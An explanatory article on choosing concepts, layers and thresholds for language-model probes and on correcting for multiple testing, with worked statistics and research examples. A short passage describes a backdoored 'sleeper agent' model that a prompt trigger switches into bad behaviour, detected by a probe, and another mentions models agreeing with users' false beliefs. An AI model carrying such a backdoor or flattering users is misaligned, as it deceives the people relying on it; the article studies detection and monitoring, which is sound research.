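# Choosing Concepts, Setting Thresholds and Reporting Results When Probing Language Models

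## What a concept probe measures and which choices it involves

A concept probe turns the numbers a language model computes while processing text into a score for a human concept, such as fear, ambition or deception. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model carries internally. Some also hope to use them as monitors, because a model's internal numbers may contain information that its written answer leaves out. The method is about a decade old. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date its first period of popularity to 2016–2019, when researchers asked whether they could recover properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length from a network's internals. Researchers now probe for much more abstract concepts, but the basic method has hardly changed.

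A probe returns a number for any text. The meaning of that number depends on which concepts the researcher looks for, which part of the model they read, how high a score must be to count, and which results they report. These choices are better made before running the probe than afterwards. A researcher who tries enough combinations and publishes the best one will have something to publish even if the model carries no trace of the concept. The reported result then looks good partly because the researcher selected it for that reason, which statisticians call a selection effect.

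### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta that turns up often in this literature, has 32 layers and works with lists of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the running list. The attention update moves information between token positions; the other comes from a small network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) that transforms each position on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the step from one layer to the next as

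$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running total $h_\ell$ is called the residual stream, and most probes take it as input. Here, an activation means the numbers at one layer and one token position. A ten-token sentence in Llama-3-8B therefore yields 320 activations of 4,096 numbers each, not counting the embeddings, and the researcher has to choose which to use. Position matters because an activation can carry information only about its own token and earlier ones, so only the activation at the last token can reflect the whole passage.

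Most probes also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this 4,096-dimensional space, so that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Interpretability researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues consider it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

### Four kinds of probe

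The simplest kind of probe is a linear classifier. The researcher gathers texts with the concept and texts without it, records an activation for each, and fits an offset and one weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. A squashing function then maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

A concept vector requires no fitting. It is usually the mean activation on texts with the concept minus the mean activation on texts without it, and a new text's score is the projection of its activation onto that difference. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed the vector only from short exchanges in which the model was asked whether it was doing something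 dangerous and answered yes or no. The vector distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, so 50% is chance.) MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this result to the two groups of prompts being so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them. The high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents danger.

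With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers work in the reverse order, finding directions first and naming them afterwards. An SAE is a second network trained without labels to rebuild activations from a few active parts out of a large dictionary. Each part, called a feature, has its own direction. Researchers usually name a feature by showing another language model the texts on which it is most active and asking for a description, so the name is a guess. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the best-known early attempt, which used single neurons of GPT-2 XL rather than SAE features. A second model tried to predict each neuron's activation from its description, and only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and real values.

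The last kind is a readout into vocabulary words, and it needs no labelled texts either. A language model's final step multiplies an activation by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, or to a concept vector. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied it to emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The vector for "desperate" raised the scores of "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", which is about as clear as such lists get. The vector for "calm" raised the score of "relax", but also those of "thought" and "amusing", so the reader has to judge whether the list represents calm. Tokens are also often fragments of words, so a readout of "photo" may or may not be the beginning of "photoperiodism", as Barez and colleagues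 point out.

### From a list of concepts to a published claim

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, describe their steps in enough detail to follow one probe from start to finish. They wanted monitors for human activities that need little compute, and say they chose ambition, investigation, democracy and envy "somewhat arbitrarily". These four are their candidate concept set, which is every concept a study looked for, including any that gave no result. Other sets are much larger. Sofroniew and colleagues used 171 emotion words, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues probed for over 100 features in seven models.

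To create the positive and negative texts, Abdelwahab and colleagues next took sentence templates from old books and had GPT-4o write two passages for each, one with ambition and one without. In one pair, Jake says "I aim to reach a million followers this year", while Sarah only wants her followers to see a post. Once another prompted model had passed 90% agreement with at least 360 hand-labelled examples, the team used it to check the labels and kept only pairs whose two passages had opposite labels. That left 11,854 passages for ambition. All of these choices, starting with the written definition, affect what the probe measures as "ambition".

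The next choices are the layer and the token position. The team tried every layer, and at each one used both the activation at the last token and the average over all tokens (called pooling). For Llama-3-8B alone, four concepts, 33 layers counting the embedding layer, and two ways of reading them make 264 combinations. The activation threshold, the score above which a probe counts as active, was 0.5. Match share is the proportion of a probe's active items that contain the concept according to an independent label. The study set no match-share threshold, the minimum match share a probe must reach before the researcher credits it with detecting the concept. Studies that sift thousands of SAE features need one, whereas Abdelwahab and colleagues reported accuracy on a test set balanced by design.

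The last choice is which examples to show. The paper's opening figure shows the output of the ambition probe at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B on a few sentences from one story. The output rises above 0.5 where the text implies ambition and falls again afterwards. The figure covers only one concept, layer and story, but the paper also plots accuracy for every layer and averages the layer-13 curve over 50 stories, so readers can check whether the example is representative.

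Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that the model infers these concepts. Their last-token probe for ambition reaches 91% accuracy at layer 15 on short passages, but this alone is not much evidence of inference, because the pooled probe already reaches 87% on the embedding layer, before the model has done any computation. Most of what the probe needed was available from the choice of words in the passages. They report this and respond with results from long stories, where the running average loses the pattern and the last-token probe keeps it, which is a fair answer for the stories.

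Sofroniew and colleagues made these choices differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. They averaged activations from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then, and showed most results for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. For contrast, they subtracted the mean across all the emotions instead of using emotion-free stories. Each vector therefore depends a little on the other 170 words in the list, and the vector for "happy" would be somewhat different if the list had fewer gloomy words. To reduce confounds, they then removed directions along which activations varied a lot on emotionally neutral text. They printed the snippets with the strongest activation and highlighted tokens above the 90th percentile.

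Studies in this literature define "active" differently. The cutoff was 0.5 on a squashed scale for the ambition probe and the top tenth of tokens for the emotion snippets, while Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as active whenever its value is above zero.

### Scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher runs a probe on 10,000 passages, of which 200 contain the concept according to human labellers. The probe is active on 250 passages, and 150 of those contain the concept.

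| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe active | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Probe inactive | 50 | 9,700 | 9,750 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The match share is 150 out of 250, or 60%. The probe is active on 150 of the 200 passages with the concept, so coverage is 75%. Intersection over union is the number of passages that are labeled with the concept and activate the probe (150), divided by the number that meet at least one of these conditions (300), which gives 0.50. The false-positive rate is 100 out of 9,800, or about 1%.

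All of these describe the same probe, and the choice among them makes a large difference to how it sounds. "A false-positive rate of 1%" sounds like a finished instrument, yet two in five of its alarms are wrong. Accuracy is worse still as a guide: the probe is right on 98.5% of the passages, and a probe that was never active would be right on 98%. (Match share also depends on how common the concept is in the test texts.)

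The names of these measures also vary. Machine-learning papers call match share "precision" and coverage "recall". Feldhus and Kopf's overview of measures in use lists specificity, purity, responsiveness, F1 and AUROC. F1 is a kind of average of match share and coverage, and is 0.67 for this probe. "Specificity" is easy to misread because it can mean something close to match share in papers on SAE features, but in medical statistics it means the share of negatives that a test doesn't flag, which is 99% for this probe.

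### Decoded, represented, used

A good score may serve to support any of three claims. The weakest is that the concept can be decoded: someone with access to the activations could predict the label better than chance. A good score on fresh texts does establish this much, though it leaves open what exactly the probe measures. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, has a neat argument here. Let $T$ be 1 when the target concept is present and 0 otherwise, let $N$ be the same for some other attribute, and compare two scores:

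$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Every text with the target scores at least 1 on $s_2$, and every text without it scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores have an AUROC of 1, but $s_2$ changes whenever $N$ does.

The same thing happens with real probes. Klein trained probes to detect whether a restaurant review praises the service, using data in which opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Among probes on Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equivalent AUROC, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. Fewer than 90 edited reviews passed the quality checks, so the exact figures are uncertain. The effect had the same direction in other settings, and it mostly disappeared when opinions of food and service were no longer correlated in the training data.

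A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions for this claim. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. Philosophers disagree about these conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition about error and objects to tying representation to one task, since that makes the notion less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the error condition redundant for beliefs but keeps counterparts of the first two. On both Harding's list and the 2024 paper's, a probe's score is evidence about only the first condition.

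The claim that the model uses the concept is causal, so to test it the researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B into SAE features. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped the output in up to 27% of cases. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6%, and the same number of random features in 1%. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found final-layer activations from which a probe read the count accurately, although changing them no longer affected the answer. It also found the reverse in middle layers, where changing activations affected the answer although a probe recovered little from them.

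Some uses of a probe don't need the causal claim. Barez and colleagues accept decoding as enough for a detector that flags inputs, but they object to judging a model safe, or claiming to understand its mechanism, from probe results alone. Klein's problem still applies to the detector, which will make errors when the attribute it partly tracks no longer coincides with the concept.

### Exploratory and confirmatory work

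Barez and colleagues think probing is most productive for generating hypotheses that causal methods then test. This is close to the older distinction in statistics between exploratory and confirmatory work. In exploratory work, the researcher searches across concepts, layers and thresholds for something worth testing, and can change course after seeing the results. Confirmatory work requires the researcher to fix all of these choices first, then run the test once on confirmation data, which nobody has used before.

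A match share of 60% estimates how well a probe performs if the researcher fully specified the probe in advance, but if it is the best result from 264 combinations tried on the same passages, it partly reflects how many combinations the researcher tried. To measure this effect, the researcher can apply the same method to a null model (a version of the model, labels or concept from which the thing sought has been removed) and record what it returns. Another option is to control an error rate over the whole search, either the familywise error rate (the probability of at least one false finding in the set of tests) or the false discovery rate (the expected share of false findings among those declared).

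A held-out test set counts as confirmation data only if it plays no part in the choices. Klein used the test data to select the most accurate probe and then tested whether the other probes were equivalent to it, so the paper labels its equivalence results descriptive. To compare rules for picking a probe, Klein picked probes using only separate development data.

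## The statistics of testing many concepts, layers and thresholds

Suppose a researcher looks for 20 concepts at 10 layers and computes a p-value for each of the 200 combinations. A p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the activations carried no information about the concept. When they really carry none, the p-value still falls below 0.05 one time in twenty. So a researcher who studies a model that represents none of the 20 concepts should expect

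$$200 \times 0.05 = 10$$

significant results. This holds whether or not the tests are independent of one another. If they are independent, the chance of getting through all 200 without a false positive is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.004%.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier, because a brain scan consists of many small volumes, called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each one separately. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put the number at 130,000 for a typical scan. Even with a cutoff of 0.001, that many tests on pure noise would give about 130 false positives. To demonstrate the problem, they scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling (Stanford Law School, *What a dead salmon reminds us about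 fMRI analysis*, 2009). The uncorrected analysis found active spots in the salmon's brain, but none remained after a correction for chance findings (Science News, *Trawling the brain*). A 2025 paper on interpretability research, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, takes its title from this experiment.

### The best of many noisy scores

Researchers seldom give all 200 results equal weight. They usually feature the best layer or the clearest concept, and this selection can inflate the reported score. Suppose all 200 scores are noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest will average about 2.75. Roughly, this is because each draw has a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding 2.58, so a set of 200 contains on average one that high.

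Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give a formula that turns this into AUROC. For a useless probe on $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative held-out texts, the variance of the AUROC is

$$\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}.$$

With 50 texts of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.058. A single useless probe averages 0.50, but the best of 200 independent ones averages about $0.50 + 2.75 \times 0.058 = 0.66$, which many readers would take for a weak but real signal. With 500 texts of each kind, the best of 200 averages only 0.55.

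Choosing a layer on the test data inflates results for real models by amounts that range from trivial to serious. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain-wave recordings, compared two ways of choosing the layer in 36 cases. Choosing it on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36 cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output when chosen on the test data, but did worse than the output when chosen on validation data. For language models, *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found much less inflation from picking the best of 12 layers, between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so 12 layers probably offer far fewer than 12 independent chances of a high score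 by luck.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports no inflation, with differences of +0.005 AUROC for one model and −0.026 for another. But it compared the fair procedure with a fixed setting of eight dimensions, not with the best-scoring setting, so these differences don't measure how much choosing the best-scoring setting would have inflated the result.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

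Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call it "double dipping" when a researcher uses the same data to select a result and then to analyse it. They ran widely used analyses on noise and got apparent findings. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how this happens. It has four conditions, A to D, with no true difference between A and B. The analyst selects the brain region where A exceeds D, then compares A with B in that region using the same data, and finds a difference with p < 0.01. This selection picks out places where noise raised A, and the same noise makes A look higher than B. The spurious difference disappears when the analyst selects the region using independent data.

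A researcher who finds the layer with the highest test AUROC and then computes a p-value for that layer on the same test set is doing the same thing. The simplest fix is to choose the layer on different data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks its layer using only the training set, so the choice cannot bias the results on the evaluation sets.

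When data are scarce, researchers can use nested cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts and set one aside. They cross-validate within the other four to choose the best layer and settings, then score only that choice on the part they set aside. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, and average the five scores. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026), a study that predicted people's life outcomes, used this design to avoid what economists call the winner's curse.

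Nested selection also shows how stable the choice of layer is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated its selection over 50 splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 was selected most often, but only in 16 of the 50 splits, and layer 29 was selected in 13. The "best layer" from a single split would therefore probably have been different on another split. The paper also reports the AUROC of every layer, in a table it labels descriptive.

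The alternatives matter even if the researcher never tests them. Suppose someone plots the gap between texts with and without a concept at ten layers, sees that layer 17 has the clearest gap, and tests and reports only that layer. If the noise had been different, they would have tested another layer. A p-value describes how the whole procedure behaves over repeated samples, including choosing the layer from the plot. If the layers were independent, always testing the most promising of ten would give a false positive $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ of the time instead of 5%. The same problem arises when someone revises a concept definition, or moves a threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, after a disappointing first look. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, points out that researchers often never document such choices, which makes the work hard or impossible to reproduce.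 Without that record, readers also can't count the alternatives.

### Why 300 sentences are always separable

Having many dimensions is a problem even when a researcher tests a single concept at a single layer. With 300 sentences and activations of 4,096 numbers each, a linear classifier can fit any set of labels.

To see why, write the activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ with 300 rows and 4,096 columns, and add a column of ones for the classifier's offset. Suppose the 300 activations lie in general position, which here means that none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. Then the 300 rows of $[X \;\; \mathbf{1}]$ are linearly independent. A matrix with 300 linearly independent rows can produce every list of 300 numbers, so for every choice of labels $y \in \{-1, +1\}^{300}$ there are weights $w$ and an offset $b$ with

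$$Xw + b\mathbf{1} = y.$$

Each sentence then gets its own label as its score. There are $2^{300}$ possible labellings, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and the classifier can fit every one of them, including the one in which every second sentence is labelled "deceptive". The argument holds for up to 4,097 sentences. It fails if, for example, two sentences have identical activations and different labels.

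Perfect accuracy on the training sentences is therefore no evidence for a concept, and it can't be used to choose between layers, since all layers can reach it. Testing on held-out sentences solves this problem, because weights that fit random labels predict new random labels no better than chance. But the selection effect remains if the researcher then searches over 200 held-out scores.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

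The classical corrections take a finished list of p-values and make the cutoff stricter. Say ten tests gave these values, in order:

0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.041, 0.09, 0.22, 0.47, 0.81.

Six of them are below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which is ten here, so the cutoff is 0.005 and two results pass. This keeps the familywise error rate at or below 0.05, because each test of a true null has a probability of at most 0.005 of passing, there are at most ten such tests, and the probability that any of them passes can't exceed the sum of their individual probabilities. The bound holds however the tests are related to each other.

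Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee with slightly looser cutoffs. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, the next at most 0.05/8, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first failure. In the example, 0.001 and 0.004 pass, but 0.012 is above 0.05/8 = 0.00625, so Holm rejects two hypotheses. To see why the looser cutoffs are safe, suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ nulls are true. Before the first false rejection, Holm can have rejected at most $m - m_0$ hypotheses, so the cutoff is at most $0.05/m_0$, which is the Bonferroni cutoff for the $m_0$ true nulls. Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so there's no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni, though it is easier to explain.

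The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the $i$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values with a cutoff of $0.05\,i/m$, finds the largest $i$ that meets its cutoff, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. If every p-value up to $t$ counts as a finding, we expect at most $mt$ false ones. With $i$ findings, the false share is then about $mt/i$, which is within 5% when $t \le 0.05\,i/m$. In the example, the fifth-smallest p-value, 0.024, is below its cutoff of 0.025, and the sixth, 0.041, is above its cutoff of 0.030. No later value meets its cutoff, so five results pass.

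| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.068 |
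| 7 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.129 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.522 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.810 |

The last column contains adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' stated preferences, defines the adjusted value at rank $i$ as the smallest $p_{(j)}\,m/j$ over all ranks $j \ge i$.

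Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 version covers any dependence by further dividing the cutoffs by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, which is 2.93 for ten tests. In the example, only the p-value of 0.001 would pass these stricter cutoffs. The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the study, so controlling it does not limit how many of the five findings in the example could be false.

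Whether a result passes also depends on the other concepts in the list. If the researcher adds 20 concepts that any probe would find, each with a p-value of 0.0001, then 0.041 moves to rank 26 of 30, its cutoff rises to 0.043, and it passes. A researcher could therefore make a doubtful result for "deception" significant by also testing easy concepts such as French, all capitals and Python code. Under Bonferroni or Holm, adding easy concepts never makes a doubtful result significant.

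Researchers often complain that Bonferroni throws away too much. Hai and Li's theory allows a rough calculation of the price. In their setting, only a share $\alpha$ of the texts carries any sign of the attribute, and the smallest share that a study of $n$ texts can detect is about

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the distance between the two groups of activations, $\delta$ the significance level, $1-\gamma$ the probability of detecting a real effect, and $z$ the corresponding point of the normal distribution. For a detection probability of 80%, moving from one test at 0.05 to 200 tests at 0.00025 raises the sum of the two $z$ values from 2.49 to 4.32. To detect the same share, the researcher needs $(4.32/2.49)^2 \approx 3$ times as many texts. That is a real cost, but language models can process 3,000 sentences almost as easily as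 1,000, so it's a weaker excuse here than in neuroscience. A researcher who can't pay it should report a negative result as inconclusive. Hai and Li make the same recommendation for audits that find no bias with too little data.

### Shuffled labels and the maximum statistic

The Bonferroni correction is too conservative when tests are strongly correlated, as they are here. A probe for ambition will give nearly the same scores at layer 15 as at layer 14, and texts with ambition may often contain envy too. A permutation test can account for these correlations without an explicit model of them.

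1. Give each sentence the full set of 20 concept labels that belongs to some other sentence, chosen by a random shuffle. This breaks any link between activations and labels but preserves the correlations among the concepts.
2. Retrain and rescore all 200 probes on the shuffled labels, and write down only the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times to get a distribution of highest scores.
4. Compare each of the 200 real scores with that distribution. Its corrected p-value is the share of shuffles in which the highest score was at least as large.

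If the scores of different concepts have different spreads, the researcher should standardise them first, or most of the maxima will come from the concept with the widest spread.

All scores in a given shuffle come from the same sentences and activations, so probes whose scores tend to rise together in the real data also do so in the shuffled data. If ten layers gave identical scores, the maximum over ten would equal the score of any one of them, and searching all ten would require no stricter threshold than testing one, though a Bonferroni correction would still divide the significance level by ten. The test has to use the maximum because the familywise error rate is the probability of any false finding in the search. If the test used a lower score, the reference distribution could always fail to cover a higher score elsewhere, as Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains.

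The shuffle must match how the data were produced. If every passage with ambition is paired with a matched passage without it, as in Abdelwahab and colleagues' data, only swaps within a pair are valid. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) deals with a similar structure by randomly swapping two layer labels within each participant, which keeps each person's repeated measurements together.

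Retraining the probes is slow, but skipping it makes the test invalid. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) probed a model's activations to try to detect whether the model had seen a benchmark during training. In simulations with no effect to detect, resampling the test items while keeping the trained probe fixed gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% for a permutation test that retrained the probe. Braun also criticises an earlier study for choosing its layer on a validation set and then reporting the result without correcting for the search over layers.

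A p-value can also be too small because the test ignores a source of variation, as happened with Braun's own most promising result. The method subtracts an estimated baseline from the probe's accuracy, but the permutation test treated this baseline as exact. When Braun re-estimated the baseline on different splits of the data, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution. Including that variation raised a p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Correcting for the number of tests would not have revealed this error, because such corrections rely on the original p-values being valid.

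There is also a practical limit on how small a permutation p-value can be. If $b$ of $N$ shuffles reach the real score, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}.$$

The extra 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, which prevents a p-value of zero. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, about 0.0099. The Bonferroni cutoff for 200 tests is 0.00025, so no result can pass with 100 shuffles per test, however strong it is. Passing would require at least 3,999 shuffles per test. Benjamini-Hochberg is less severely affected, but at least 40 of the 200 tests would need the smallest possible p-value before any could pass. The same limits apply if the null scores come from models with randomized weights instead of shuffled labels.

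The maximum-statistic test can still work with 100 shuffles, because it compares all 200 scores with one distribution, so the 0.05 level needs no further division. A score passes at that level if at most four of the 100 shuffled maxima reach it. But a cutoff based on 100 values is imprecise, so a result close to it is worth rerunning with more shuffles.

Published papers come close to these floors. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which tested whether removing a direction harms a model more than removing random ones, used 500 random directions. Its smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, low enough for Holm's correction over its eight main tests. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) ran two permutation tests on each of five text representations, with 200 shuffles per test. It reports a p-value of 0.00498 for all ten tests, which is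 1/201, the smallest value possible with 200 shuffles. All ten would narrowly pass a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.005, but an eleventh test would have lowered the cutoff to about 0.0045, and none would have passed. Because the p-values are identical, readers have to compare the scores to tell which result is strongest.

### Methods built for learned features

An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, many of them correlated. Researchers have adapted three more specialised methods to this kind of problem.

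Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, constructed without looking at the labels so that it has the same correlations with the other features as the original does. The researcher fits one classifier to all originals and copies together and computes for each feature

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

the weight of the original minus the weight of its copy. A feature with nothing to contribute is as likely to lose to its copy as to win. The number of features that lose by at least $t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones win by at least $t$. The procedure takes the smallest $t$ for which

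$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

and this keeps the false discovery rate below $q$.

Enkhbayar applied this to layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, too many to estimate their correlations reliably, so the study kept the 512 with the highest average activation. With $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 of these. The study chose the 512 without looking at the labels, so the choice doesn't bias the test, but it left 98% of the features untested, including the rare ones that researchers often care about.

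The guarantee also requires copies that are statistically interchangeable with the originals. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution, but SAE features are often exactly zero. One of the ten top-ranked features is active on only 5% of inputs, a pattern that a Gaussian copy can't reproduce. The 10% false discovery rate is therefore approximate, and the size of the error is unknown.

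Some of Enkhbayar's interpretations also go further than the method allows. The paper concludes that 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also miss the cutoff because there is too little data or because another feature carries the same information. The paper treats features with strongly negative $W$ as misleading, although useless features should have negative values half the time. It also cites as validation that selected features have $W$ values 5.4 times as large as those of rejected features, which is circular because $W$ was used to select them.

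Carlson developed a method for economists who want to find out which ideas appear more often in one group of texts than in another, such as survey answers from people who did or didn't receive some information. The method uses the language model only to measure the texts. An SAE turns each text into about 10,000 yes-or-no entries, one per feature, and the researcher tests every entry for a difference between the groups. The tests control the k-FWER, which is the probability of making $k$ or more false findings. With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary familywise error rate, while larger values allow more false findings and give the tests more power.

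Unlike knockoffs, this doesn't require a model of how the features are distributed, and it allows many more features than texts. The guarantee holds only in large samples, though Carlson argues that a few hundred texts give useful power. In three existing economics datasets, Carlson reports automatically recovering known findings, qualifying others and adding new ones. Readers need to check which $k$ was chosen. If $k$ is 10 and the method declares 12 findings, nine of them could be false without violating the guarantee.

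The researcher still chooses the SAE, the way to combine activations over a text, and $k$. Carlson suggests preregistering these choices. He also thinks that trying different SAEs to get a desired result would rarely work, because they tend to learn similar features. A sceptic can check this by running several SAEs, since Carlson says a full run takes about an hour on one rented GPU.

The hierarchical approach starts with coarse questions and refines them only where there is something to find. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) groups the units of a layer into a tree, with the whole layer at the top, clusters of correlated units below it and single units at the bottom. Each test asks whether a cluster carries information about the target beyond what the rest of the layer carries, and takes the maximum over the units in the cluster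 as its statistic. Only if a cluster passes does the procedure test its parts. A cluster $C$ in a layer of $M$ units must have a p-value of at most

$$0.05 \times \frac{|C|}{M}.$$

In a layer of 4,096 units, the whole layer has to pass at a significance level of 0.05, a cluster of 64 units at 0.0008, and a single unit at 0.000012. If several units carry the same information, each may add nothing to the others, but their cluster can still pass. The test then supports only the conclusion that the information is somewhere in that cluster.

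The error control requires valid p-values and a tree that doesn't depend on the data used for testing, so the study built its trees on a separate sample. The procedure recovered the right clusters in a simulation and found known DNA motifs in a model that predicts gene regulation in zebrafish embryos. Nobody seems to have tried it on a language model. It controls the error rate separately in each layer's tree, so a researcher who applies it to ten layers at 0.05 has ten chances of a false finding. To make a claim about the whole model, the researcher would need to use 0.005 per layer.

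### What published corrections leave out

A correction covers only the tests the researcher includes in it, and choosing that family of tests often matters more than choosing between Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg. The study of brains and language models mentioned above compared pairs of layers in 416 brain regions, and corrected over the regions but separately for each pair. Twelve layers form 66 pairs, so even if no region differed for any pair, we would expect about three pairs to show at least one "significant" region. *Incoherent Values?* similarly corrects within each model but not across models. That is reasonable if each model is a separate question, but not if the main claim is that at least one model passed.

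*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measures how the direction that separates true from false statements changes when the prompt includes background text. It compares relevant text with five kinds of random text, in four models and on eight datasets, which makes 160 tests in each of two tables. The tables star every result with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, and an appendix gives the Bonferroni-corrected version. About eight stars per table could arise by chance. The table for directional change has 62, so multiple testing can't explain most of them.

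The study's more interesting conclusion is that larger models register relevance through direction and smaller ones through magnitude, which the paper infers because 51 of those 62 stars belong to the two larger models. None of the 320 p-values tests this conclusion, so the correction doesn't cover it. It rests on comparing two larger models with two smaller ones, from different families and with different training. All 320 p-values also come from the final layer, although the same paper finds that truth directions with and without context are most alike in the middle layers.

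*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranks a model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention update, by how strongly they respond to the contrast in each of two tasks: agreeing with a user's false belief and evaluating false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads are the same for both tasks. Two random sets of 15 from the model's 208 heads would share about one head on average, and the p-values for the overlap are very small in all twelve models tested. The study also applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to its grid of interventions.

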